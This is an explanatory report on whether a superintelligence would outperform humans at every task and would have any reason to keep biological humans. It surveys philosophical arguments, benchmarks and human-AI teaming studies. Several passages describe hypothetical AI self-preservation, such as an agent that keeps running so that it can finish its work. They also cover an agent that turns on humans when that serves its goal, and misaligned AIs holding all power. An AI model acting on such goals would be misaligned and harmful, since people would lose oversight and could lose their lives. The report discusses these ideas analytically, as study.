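# Would a superintelligence surpass humans at every task, and would it stay interested in biological humans?

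## What the question means: superintelligence, tasks, biological humans and interest

An artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Since the 1960s writers have debated what such a system could do, and some have asked whether it would have any reason to keep people around. One argument is that a superintelligence would not need humans because it would do better than them at everything it attempts, and that it could improve them but might not want to. On this argument, it would keep humans, or create new ones, only if its goals gave it a reason to. Several words in the argument, including "task", "human" and "interest", have more than one ordinary meaning, and the argument changes depending on which meaning is used.

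### Superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how later ones would work because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

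In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so the term covers far more than calculation or puzzle-solving. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) added planning, philosophy, persuasion and manipulation to the things such a system would do extremely well. He left open how anyone would build it and whether it would be conscious. One can therefore ask whether a superintelligence would take an interest in humans, in the sense of devoting time and materials to them, without first settling whether it feels anything.

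Being unbeatable in one field does not make a system superintelligent. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom says that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not qualify because it was smart only at chess, and even there it was not vastly better than the best humans. Google's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is vastly better than humans at chess, but its abilities are still too narrow. In a 100-game match described in lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, it won 28 games and lost none against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, though it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero went on to master Go, but it could not make coffee, order a meal, pass a philosophy course or negotiate a salary.

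A system that only matched the best human experts in every field would not be a superintelligence either. If it equalled the best surgeon at surgery, the best barrister at law and the best physicist at physics, it would have a breadth no living person has, but it would not surpass the best human in any of those fields. In *Superintelligent*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky grades performance within a single domain. A "par-human" system does about as well as most humans, a "weakly superhuman" one beats all of them most of the time, and a "strongly superhuman" one beats all of them by a significant margin. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose terms the University of Notre Dame notes adopt, writes "AI" for the human level, "AI+" for anything above it and "AI++" for intelligence as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's. The argument about humans concerns AI++.

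The line between many expert-level systems and one superintelligence is less clear than these grades suggest. Software is easy to copy, and a large, well-organised population of expert systems might together do what no expert could. In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. But his later book includes a category of "collective superintelligence". The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* describes this as a group of smaller intellects working together, which improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better. So a collective can qualify, but only if it is much better integrated than a company and outdoes humans in practically every field.

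Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence would still be subject to physical law and lack some knowledge. For example, it might not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. But a human should not be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low, because it would already have seen any reason the human had for thinking so and corrected for it.

### What counts as a task

Good wrote about intellectual activities and Bostrom about fields, but the argument about humans usually has a wider scope. According to the University of Notre Dame notes, AI++ systems could do anything vastly better than a human can, including settling political and ethical problems, making art and cooking. Because cooking is partly physical, the definition of superintelligence extends to it only if we also assume that the system would design and direct machines able to do physical work.

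A superintelligence could not do better than humans at tasks that people already do as well as possible. Two competent players of noughts and crosses, for example, will always draw, however intelligent they are. Yudkowsky allows for such cases by requiring a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or optimal in each domain, "optimal" meaning that nothing could do better.

### Biological humans and their near relations

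A biological human is a living human body and brain. An enhanced human is a biological human with increased capacities, such as someone who takes a drug that improves memory. Bostrom counts genetic selection, schooling, good infant nutrition and notepads as enhancements, so by his standard nearly every reader of this report is already enhanced. A wiki entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala lists genetic engineering and brain-computer interfaces among the ways humans might become superintelligent.

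An emulation is a particular person's brain, scanned and run as software. In the procedure Bostrom outlines, technicians would image a brain slice by slice, and software would assemble the images into a detailed three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections. A large enough computer would then run the map, using models of how each basic element behaves. If the procedure worked, the person's memory and personality would survive the transfer. A violinist's emulation would remember her concerts but would have no living body.

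There is no sharp boundary between the enhanced human and the emulation. The University of Notre Dame notes adapt a case from Chalmers in which a woman called Maria has her neurons replaced one at a time by silicon devices that do the same job. She would seemingly notice nothing at any step, yet at the end she has no neurons left. Whether she is still Maria is a question about personal identity, but once the rest of her body has been replaced too, she is no longer a biological human either way.

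A stored record is information about a person, or a preserved remnant of one, with no mind running in it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the examples of a brain kept in amber and a digital file of how somebody's atoms used to be arranged. Both examples come from *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A machine might later turn such a file into an emulation, but until then the record can't think or complain.

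A facsimile is a being that its maker has designed to resemble humans in the ways the maker values, and altered in the rest. If a superintelligence valued nothing about people except their conversation, it might build creatures that talk as humans do but never sleep or grow old. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* mentions something similar, the "puppets" an AI could build by taking a human body apart and rearranging the pieces. Because a facsimile differs from a biological human in what its maker has altered, it could still be made of flesh and blood, and might look nearly the same under a microscope.

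These distinctions affect how one counts outcomes. For example, a superintelligence could hold a complete archive of everyone who ever lived even if no living people remained. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws a similar distinction when it sets aside outcomes in which emulated minds hold an appreciable share of the power.

### Four things that "interested in humans" can mean

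The simplest kind of interest in something is finding it useful. For most of history, people kept horses because horses pulled ploughs and carried riders. That interest was strong, but it lasted only until engines did the same work better.

Finding something worth studying is different from caring what happens to it. An entomologist may spend her whole career studying beetles, know more about them than anyone alive, and kill and pin several thousand of them. Her interest in what beetles can teach her gives her a reason to want some beetles, or at least specimens, but it doesn't require her to care how any particular beetle fares.

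People also want to help or change things, as they do with pets. They pay for their dogs' operations, but they also train them, neuter them and breed some for flatter faces. Some of this is for the dogs' good and some of it suits the owners' taste, and owners may not be able to tell which is which. An agent with this kind of interest in humans would want to change them, perhaps to make them healthier, cleverer or more convenient for the agent.

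Lastly, one can value a thing's existence, as people do with friends. Someone who cares about a friend does not want a wittier replacement, even if the swap had no downside, and keeps caring after the friend is no longer useful. Bostrom observes that a true friend also wants to remain one, so someone trying to become a person who wished you harm would not be your friend now.

People's interest in an animal can change from one kind to another. They kept horses for several thousand years because horses were useful. The economy no longer runs on horses, but plenty remain, which *But why would the AI kill us?* attributes to some people liking them and enjoying having them around. A large part of the dispute is whether a superintelligence could similarly go from finding humans useful to being fond of them.

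### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with another goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of a tax return. Most people in modern societies want to file one because failing to would cause trouble that interferes with everything else they want. If the tax were abolished, they would drop the goal without regret. Someone who doesn't much like children may still decide to have one, expecting to come to value that child for its own sake. When that happens, the parent has acquired a new final goal.

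An agent can pursue the same thing for its own sake or as a means to something else. Most humans place some final value on staying alive. An artificial agent might place none on it and still try to keep running, because it could not finish its work if somebody switched it off.

Interest in humans because they are useful is always instrumental, while valuing their existence the way people value friends is final. An interest in studying or improving humans can be either. A superintelligence might study people to predict what they will do while they can still obstruct it, or simply because it wants to know about them. It might cure diseases because healthy workers get more done, or because it wants people to be well.

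Final and instrumental goals can produce the same behavior for years, then different behavior when circumstances change. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It cooperates with humans as long as that gets it more digits. If it comes to expect more digits from destroying them, it will turn on them at once, without any change in its final goal.

### The argument in four premises

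With these terms in place the argument is short.

1. A superintelligence would be better than biological humans at every task it attempts.
2. So it would not need biological humans.
3. It could improve biological humans, but being able to improve them does not make it want to.
4. Unless its goals concern biological humans, it will neither keep the ones there are nor make new ones.

The first premise compares the superintelligence with humans. The second is that if the superintelligence does every job better, it does not need a person for any of them. *Its Favorite Things*, another page of the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the broader claim that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. The word "need" matters because even a party that is worse at everything can gain from trade, which economists explain by comparative advantage.

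The third premise is that a superintelligence's abilities do not determine its motives. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be able, among other things, to end ageing and disease, control human moods in fine detail and greatly enlarge people's intellectual and emotional capacities. Whether it would use these powers for humans depends on its goals, and he sees nothing implausible in a superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity, or in one that wants only to manufacture paperclips. The general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal is called the orthogonality thesis.

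In the fourth premise, a goal "concerns" biological humans if it is a final goal with humans in its content. "Keep some humans alive" and "learn everything about humans" both qualify. "Understand complicated minds" does not, because a superintelligence with that goal might turn to people for a time, but only as a means. The second premise would then apply to them as it would to any other tool. Redwood Research makes a related claim about misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals conflict with what their developers intended. It says that humans would die if such AIs held effectively all the power, did not care about humans and had no outside incentive to spare them. The four premises do not state the conditions about power and outside incentives.

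The fourth premise is also a conditional, and it doesn't establish whether a superintelligence's goals would concern humans. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* further claims that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little, but a reader could accept all four premises and reject that claim. Preserving existing humans and creating new ones are also separate matters. A superintelligence could protect everyone now alive and never create another person, or it could let the species die out and, long afterwards, build new humans from its records.

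## The argument that a superintelligence would do everything better than humans

The quickest argument that a superintelligence would do everything better than humans is that it would do so by definition. Bostrom defines superintelligence as superior to humans in practically every field, which makes the claim close to trivial, though "practically every" allows a few exceptions. Most of the disagreement is about whether anyone could build such a system, which the definition doesn't settle.

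People who think such a system is possible usually rely on four claims:

1. The brain is a physical system, and human abilities come from physical processes.
2. Evolution did not bring the brain to the limits that physics sets on speed, size, energy use and lifespan.
3. Engineers, or the software itself, can speed up, copy, merge and edit software in ways that nobody can do to a brain.
4. A system that lacks a skill can build a tool or a successor that has it.

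The claim about building tools gets the least attention, although the word "everything" depends on it.

### The brain as a physical system

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that the brain is a machine in the same sense as the heart, because its parts and their interactions follow laws. A close enough simulation of those parts would behave roughly as the brain does, and so would be an artificial system with human-level intelligence. He calls this the equivalence premise. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside the objection from philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block that an emulation could act intelligently without having a mind. That seems fair here, because a machine could design a better bridge than any engineer whether or not it understood what a bridge is.

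Chalmers's other argument for the equivalence premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. This argument is weaker than it looks because evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, as Chalmers acknowledges. We would see its success on Earth even if it rarely succeeded elsewhere, because planets where it failed have no observers. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over 50%, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

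### What evolution left unimproved

The existence of human-level intelligence doesn't show that higher levels are possible. The case for them starts with the brain's hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a list of such advantages from Bostrom's 2014 book. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at most 120 metres a second, while processors can exchange signals at the speed of light.

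Slow signals also limit how large a brain can be. Suppose any two parts of a brain must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. A nerve signal covers 60 centimetres in half that time, so the brain can't be more than 60 centimetres across or have a volume above about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system under the same constraint could be the size of a dwarf planet. Humans also hold only four or five items in working memory, tire after a few hours and decline after a few decades.

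A processor's speed advantage over a neuron doesn't translate directly into faster thinking, because a thought takes more than one processor cycle and the brain makes up for its slow neurons by running almost 100 billion of them at once. Adding processors to a computer speeds up a job only to the extent that the job can be split into parts that run in parallel. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives the standard formula, Amdahl's law: if a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, *n* processors do the job 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as one. With *f* at 95%, a thousand processors are nearly 20 times as fast as one, and adding more can never make the job more than 20 times as fast. Bostrom himself thought in 2014 that the brain's computing power still compared well with that of digital computers.

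The human brain would be unbeatable only if evolution had happened to stop at or near the highest intelligence that physics allows. Chalmers thinks this would be a surprising coincidence, and the top speed of nerve signals, 120 metres a second, gives no reason to think it happened.

### Copying, merging and editing

Software has advantages that don't depend on faster hardware. Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child in the United States costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, after which the child still has to learn a trade. Anyone with spare hardware could copy a digital worker who had already learned one. If a billion copies pooled their memories every hour, each would know whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. The earliest emulations probably couldn't do this, because two people's brains don't store memories in a common format. Other digital minds might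 be able to, and Sotala mentions proposals for merging separate minds altogether.

A digital mind could also experiment on itself. It might make a thousand copies, change something different in each, test them all for months and keep the best. Better algorithms can matter more than better hardware. On one production-planning problem, performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster machines account for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000.

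Editing can go wrong too. Sotala describes an emulation that relieves its stress about friends dying by giving itself the delusion that they are always alive. It may then no longer want to undo the change. A careful system would test changes on copies first, but it would need to know what to test for.

### Equivalence, extension and amplification

Chalmers adds two steps to the equivalence premise. The first, the extension premise, is that human-level AI will lead to AI+, the level above it. Whether it does depends on how people make the human-level AI. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but improving the process of reproduction doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Emulation has a similar problem, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Ordinary programs and learning algorithms are more promising because programmers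 can nearly always improve them.

The amplification premise is that AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, will lead to AI++, or superintelligence. It rests on Good's argument about machines that design better machines. Chalmers points out that this argument requires a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

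How intelligent later generations become depends heavily on whether the gains shrink. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started, however many generations follow. A system 21% more intelligent than the cleverest human would be remarkable, but it would not surpass us by as much as we surpass mice.

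Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who was not vastly more intelligent than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. But Turing is a hand-picked example, and the history of science is less encouraging. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated from four lists of important advances that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. Others in the discussion suggested that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. The estimate is informal, but if AI design works the same way, each generation would have to do far more work for the same gain. Chalmers also gives a safer reply, that a modest gain in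 intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have many of the same effects.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* reports another objection to amplification, from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. Plenty of people have IQs of 130 and some of 160, yet none has managed to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100. This is good evidence that being clever does not enable you to rebuild a brain. It is weaker evidence about software, because designers can open, read and rerun it.

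### From most tasks to every task

A system could be faster than us, easier to copy and far better at mathematics, and still be worse at comforting a frightened child. Chalmers notes that intelligence might go along with an ability to calculate and have little to do with wisdom, and that skills found together in humans need not occur together in machines.

Chalmers's solution is to separate two capacities. The first, G, helps its owner create systems with more of the same capacity, as programming ability might. The second, H, can be any skill we care about. His argument requires only that more G bring a greater ability to create systems that have H, which is weaker than requiring that more G always bring more H. In his example, H is happiness. A brilliant designer need not be happier than a poor one, but it is more plausible that she would be better at creating happy systems.

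Sotala reaches a similar conclusion by considering mental modules, the parts of a mind that each specialise in one kind of information. Humans find faces easy and algebra hard partly because we have specialised machinery for faces. He writes that a mind that could design new modules for whatever it needed "might eventually outperform biological minds in any domain", even on hardware no better than ours. *Superintelligence 5* expresses the same idea by distinguishing direct from indirect reach. Different kinds of superintelligence would be good at different tasks, but each could eventually create the others, so their indirect reach would be the same.

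This step extends the claim from "most tasks" to "everything it attempts", and it depends on two conditions. First, it must be possible to build something that can do the task, so tasks that need a human by definition are a separate problem. Second, the system must be able to tell whether it has succeeded. This is easy in chess, but to write jokes that make people laugh, the system needs data on what people laugh at or a very good model of them.

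The system also needs time and materials. If a patient needs surgery within five minutes, and the superintelligence has a camera and a loudspeaker in the room but no surgical robot, a human surgeon who is there will operate better, even if the superintelligence could have built a better robotic surgeon by next year. The claim is therefore easier to defend if it says that a superintelligence would do better at everything it attempts, given the chance to prepare.

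### Whether intelligence has a single scale

The writer Kevin Kelly rejects the whole comparison in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, The Technium. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, because animals think in different ways. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is dim in other respects. Kelly concludes that if intelligence has no single scale, "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

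*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, uses baseball to explain how a machine could be more intelligent than a human even if the skills that make up intelligence have no common unit. Playing centre field takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, which have no common unit either. Yet every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than the blogger, because each of them beats him at every one of those skills. One reader objected that we know which skills make up centre field but not which make up intelligence. That is true, but the argument about humans compares results task by task, so it doesn't need a list of the skills that make up intelligence.

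Kelly also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will lose to specialists. The baseball example doesn't address this argument. Machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut better than we can, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

But trade-offs limit what one tool of a given size can do. A penknife with forty blades makes a poor saw, but a workshop has room for both a good saw and a good screwdriver. If machines as a class already beat individual humans at physical feats, a system that could build and direct all of them would have the range that Kelly says no single machine has. Its competitors would face that range whether or not the system counts as a single entity.

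In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence comes in degrees, but they deny that anyone can reduce it to one number without arbitrary choices. They expect AI to show "strange intelligence", meaning that it will be superhuman in some areas, subhuman in others, and occasionally foolish even while performing brilliantly. They think even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious.

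A superintelligence could build the skills it knew it lacked, but it couldn't fix weaknesses it hadn't discovered. The arguments for Good's machine that surpasses *all* human intellectual activities therefore support only a system that is better at nearly everything, with odd failures that become rarer as it finds and fixes them.

### Whether mathematics can model a mind

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think no machine will reach even human-level intelligence. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue, so there is no such model for a program to implement. They concluded that machines can't have general intelligence, because it requires the ability to hold a human conversation.

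Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give a more general version in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. The human organism is a complex system, by which they mean that it evolves, responds to context, keeps exchanging energy with its surroundings and never settles into a fixed set of possible states. They hold that mathematics can model such systems only partially, for limited purposes, and that faster computers will not change this.

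The technical part concerns ergodicity. A process X is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all cases at once:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once has 90% of what she started with, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average across all players is about 130 times the original stake, while a typical player has about 0.5% of hers.

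Machine learning assumes that a system will meet the same mix of cases in use as it met in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if human life is non-ergodic, this assumption always fails, and excellent results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that a machine that learns from the past has no guarantee of success in a changing world, but humans don't have one either. To surpass us, a machine only needs to handle change better than we do. Rapaport makes this point about self-driving cars in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). Landgrebe and Smith want the reliability of a mathematical proof, but Rapaport thinks it would be enough for the cars to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

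Rapaport also says that they have shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, and have not ruled out new kinds of model. He denies that an AI has to reproduce the brain. Simon (2023), reviewing their book, says their master argument assumes that general intelligence would require an adequate model of a fully complex system, whether the brain or its environment. Aeroplanes are a reason to doubt such assumptions, because engineers took inspiration from flapping wings but built aircraft with fixed wings and propellers.

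Their reply to the physical argument is better. Simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything around them, which nobody can measure. Even a perfect simulation would follow only one of the many courses the brain might have taken. The measurement problem rules out copying a brain particle by particle, but not Chalmers's version, which requires only that the simulation reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Following only one course isn't a defect either, since a living person does the same.

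Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who accept that a computer could calculate a complex system's behaviour if someone knew the equations and the starting conditions. So their disagreement with Chalmers is largely about what people will be able to find out. They may be right that emulation is impossible, but the failure of the mathematics tried so far is not enough to show that it will never be achieved.

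### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas offered a different proof of impossibility in 1961. Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic contains a true sentence it cannot prove. Lucas thought a human could see that the sentence was true, and so he could do something that any machine F that works like a formal system could not. He wrote, "I deduce that I cannot be F after all" (quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, 2025). The physicist Roger Penrose has since defended a related view.

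But Gödel's sentence is certain to be true only if F is consistent. A mathematician can often convince herself that a small system is consistent, but she has no way to do so for one as complicated as a human mind. Most human minds also hold a few beliefs that contradict each other.

Chalmers replies that nothing in his argument requires an AI to be a formal system, or even a computer in the usual sense. Penrose attributes the extra human ability to quantum processes in the brain. If he is right, engineers could try to build devices that use the same processes. Even if Lucas were entirely right, humans would have an advantage at recognising one kind of arithmetical truth, which would not help them outperform a machine at surgery or law.

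### Bodies, experiments and twenty watts

Kelly says that we think with our whole bodies, citing the network of nerves in the gut. Some skills also need a body. Chilson and Schwitzgebel count grasping an object with five fingers as a use of intelligence, and a chatbot can't do it. According to the University of Notre Dame notes, which defend the possibility of human-level AI, the robots of the time were nowhere near duplicating human physical abilities, but there was no apparent obstacle in principle to giving an artificial brain a suitable artificial body. If the nerves in the gut matter, an engineer could imitate those too.

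Kelly's objection to "thinkism", his word for the belief that progress needs only more intelligence, is stronger. No amount of thought will reveal how cells age if nobody has collected the data. Experiments take time, and a superintelligence would have to wait as long as a biologist for a mouse to grow old. It might choose better experiments and run more of them at once, so the delay would slow it without putting humans ahead. The objection counts against stories in which a superintelligence solves all of medicine in an afternoon.

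The human brain runs on about 20 watts. In 2022 the supercomputer Frontier reached about 10¹⁸ calculations a second and drew about 20 megawatts, a million times as much power. Sotala cites estimates that emulating one brain in real time would probably take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ calculations a second. An AI that didn't copy the brain might need much less, with estimates as low as 10¹¹. The published figures for running a mind therefore differ by a factor of 100 trillion.

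However, a machine can be less efficient than a human and still be more capable. A crane, for example, uses far more energy than a porter but lifts more. If a superintelligence needed the output of a power station, its high running costs would affect whether human labour was worth paying for, but it could still do every task better than us.

### What tests of current systems can show

Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence that AI is on its way to general ability. Much of that evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing systems. One benchmark, SWE-bench, contains 2,294 software problems from real projects. The leading systems had reported scores of nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting those scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model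 often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, presumably because these had been in their training data.

Leaked answers inflate a model's score, while faulty tests that reject correct solutions lower it. Landgrebe and Smith focus mainly on leaked answers. They compare SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that uses private code to limit leaks. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out. They concede that some of the difference between the two tests comes from the harder problems. Scores from a test's first release are also a poor guide to what later models can do.

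Other kinds of test have similar weaknesses. When researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess them, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. AI models used to mark another model's answers tend to favour longer ones.

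All this is a reason to distrust individual scores, particularly on questions that have been public for years, but it isn't evidence that the abilities are missing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's advice applies both to silly mistakes, which don't show that a system lacks general intelligence, and to high IQ scores, which don't show that it can do anything except IQ tests. The most informative tests use unfamiliar, unpublished problems and include many kinds of task.

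Landgrebe and Smith point to large software projects as an area where people still have an edge. They say AI-written code often ignores how the rest of the system fits together, which raises maintenance costs and sometimes causes outages. They also say language models are very effective in software engineering when somebody reviews their output carefully. If so, a human and a machine together can do better than the machine alone, at least for now.

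### Human-machine teams

Chess has the longest record of teams that combine people and computers. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer, and they drew 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the computers seem to have removed much of his advantage. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were unusually good at deciding which program to consult and when to doubt it.

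For some years people cited that result as a model for working with AI. But the best programs now play so far above any human that a person who overrules them will usually make the move worse. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days for each move, almost every game is a draw. People did improve the play in 2005, but they contribute less now because the programs' mistakes have become too few and too subtle for a person to catch.

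There is also evidence from beyond chess. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The marketing site Martech Zone reports the difference as a Hedges' *g* of −0.23, a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

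Combining people with AI tended to improve results where people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes a test of spotting fake reviews in which AI alone was right 73% of the time. People alone did worse, and giving them the final decision in tasks of this kind lowered the score. People can improve on the AI's answers only if they can tell when it is wrong, and people who are worse at a task are usually worse at that too.

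MIT Sloan reports that combinations of humans and AI often fell short at making decisions but showed promise at creating things. Someone drafting an article with an AI can keep the good paragraphs and rewrite the rest, but someone deciding whether something is fake or genuine can only accept or reject the AI's answer.

According to the abstract on The Living Library, the experiments came from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they involved much weaker AI than people use now, and the averages may have changed since. But if people contribute most where they are better than the AI, they will have fewer ways to help as the AI improves, and they would have none if a system were better at every part of a task.

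## Tasks with a ceiling and tasks that only a human can do

Even with unlimited time to prepare, a superintelligence would not beat humans at every task. Some tasks have a best possible result that people can already reach, so a machine could only match them. Other tasks require a human to do them, so a machine's result would not count however good it was.

### Games with perfect play

Draughts has the same kind of ceiling as noughts and crosses, though it took far more work to find. Schaeffer and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that the game ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to check one by one, so the team worked backwards from the end of the game until they knew the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Then they searched forwards from the opening until every line of play that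 mattered reached one of those positions. This gave them a strategy that never loses with either side.

A superintelligence could therefore never beat that program. The best human players are nearly as hard to beat. Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest player ever, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991.

But the ceiling applies only against an opponent who makes no mistakes. The proof shows how to avoid losing, but not always how to win after the other side blunders. One ten-piece position takes 279 moves to win, counting both players' moves. A superintelligence could steer human opponents into positions like that and win games that the program would only draw. So it would do at least as well as any human against a perfect player, and probably better than any human against everyone else.

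### Limits from physics and logic

Weather forecasting seems to have a ceiling too. In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, which suggested that forecasts would fail after about two weeks. If all errors grew at that rate, each halving of the errors in the starting measurements would extend forecasts by five days. But Edward Lorenz, known for the "butterfly effect", argued that small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Each halving would then add less time than the one before, and even nearly perfect measurements would not extend forecasts past a fixed limit.

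Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week figure. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to make forecasts for 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 forecasts that they adjusted over a longer period, some skill remained at 33 days.

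No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method requires knowing how the weather turned out. The adjusted starting conditions also helped much less in a second model, Pangu-Weather, where the improvement peaked at 21%, so some of the adjustment must have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. GraphCast's grid squares were one degree across, or about 110 kilometres at the equator, so it could not represent the small disturbances that Lorenz worried about. The ceiling may be higher than two weeks, but these results don't show that forecasting has no ceiling.

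A superintelligence would have plenty of room to beat human forecasters within the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. For a day beyond that limit, such as a particular day next spring, no one could do better than the averages for the time of year, which a person can look up in a table.

Logic sets limits as well. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly say, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to check whether the second will stop, then does the opposite of the answer. It would run forever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever", so the first program would be wrong either way. Mathematicians call such problems undecidable.

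A superintelligence running on a computer could not solve Turing's halting problem in general, but people have no general method either. Turing's proof doesn't rule out solving individual cases. For example, a program could check every even number above two in turn and stop if it found one that isn't the sum of two primes. A mathematician might prove that this program never stops, and a superintelligence might do so sooner.

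These ceilings weaken the claim from "better" to "at least as good", but they don't give a superintelligence any use for people. If a human and a machine can both force a draw at draughts, the machine has no reason to ask the human to play.

### Tasks that depend on who does them

Forecasts about AI often leave out tasks that require a human. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers in October 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. But respondents were told to ignore any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. A jury that admits only humans would exclude a machine even if it could weigh the evidence better than any juror.

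A footrace for humans has a similar rule. A motorcycle covers 100 metres faster than any sprinter, but anyone who rode one in the Olympic final would be disqualified. The organisers could change the rule, as a legislature could for juries, but the race would then be a different event.

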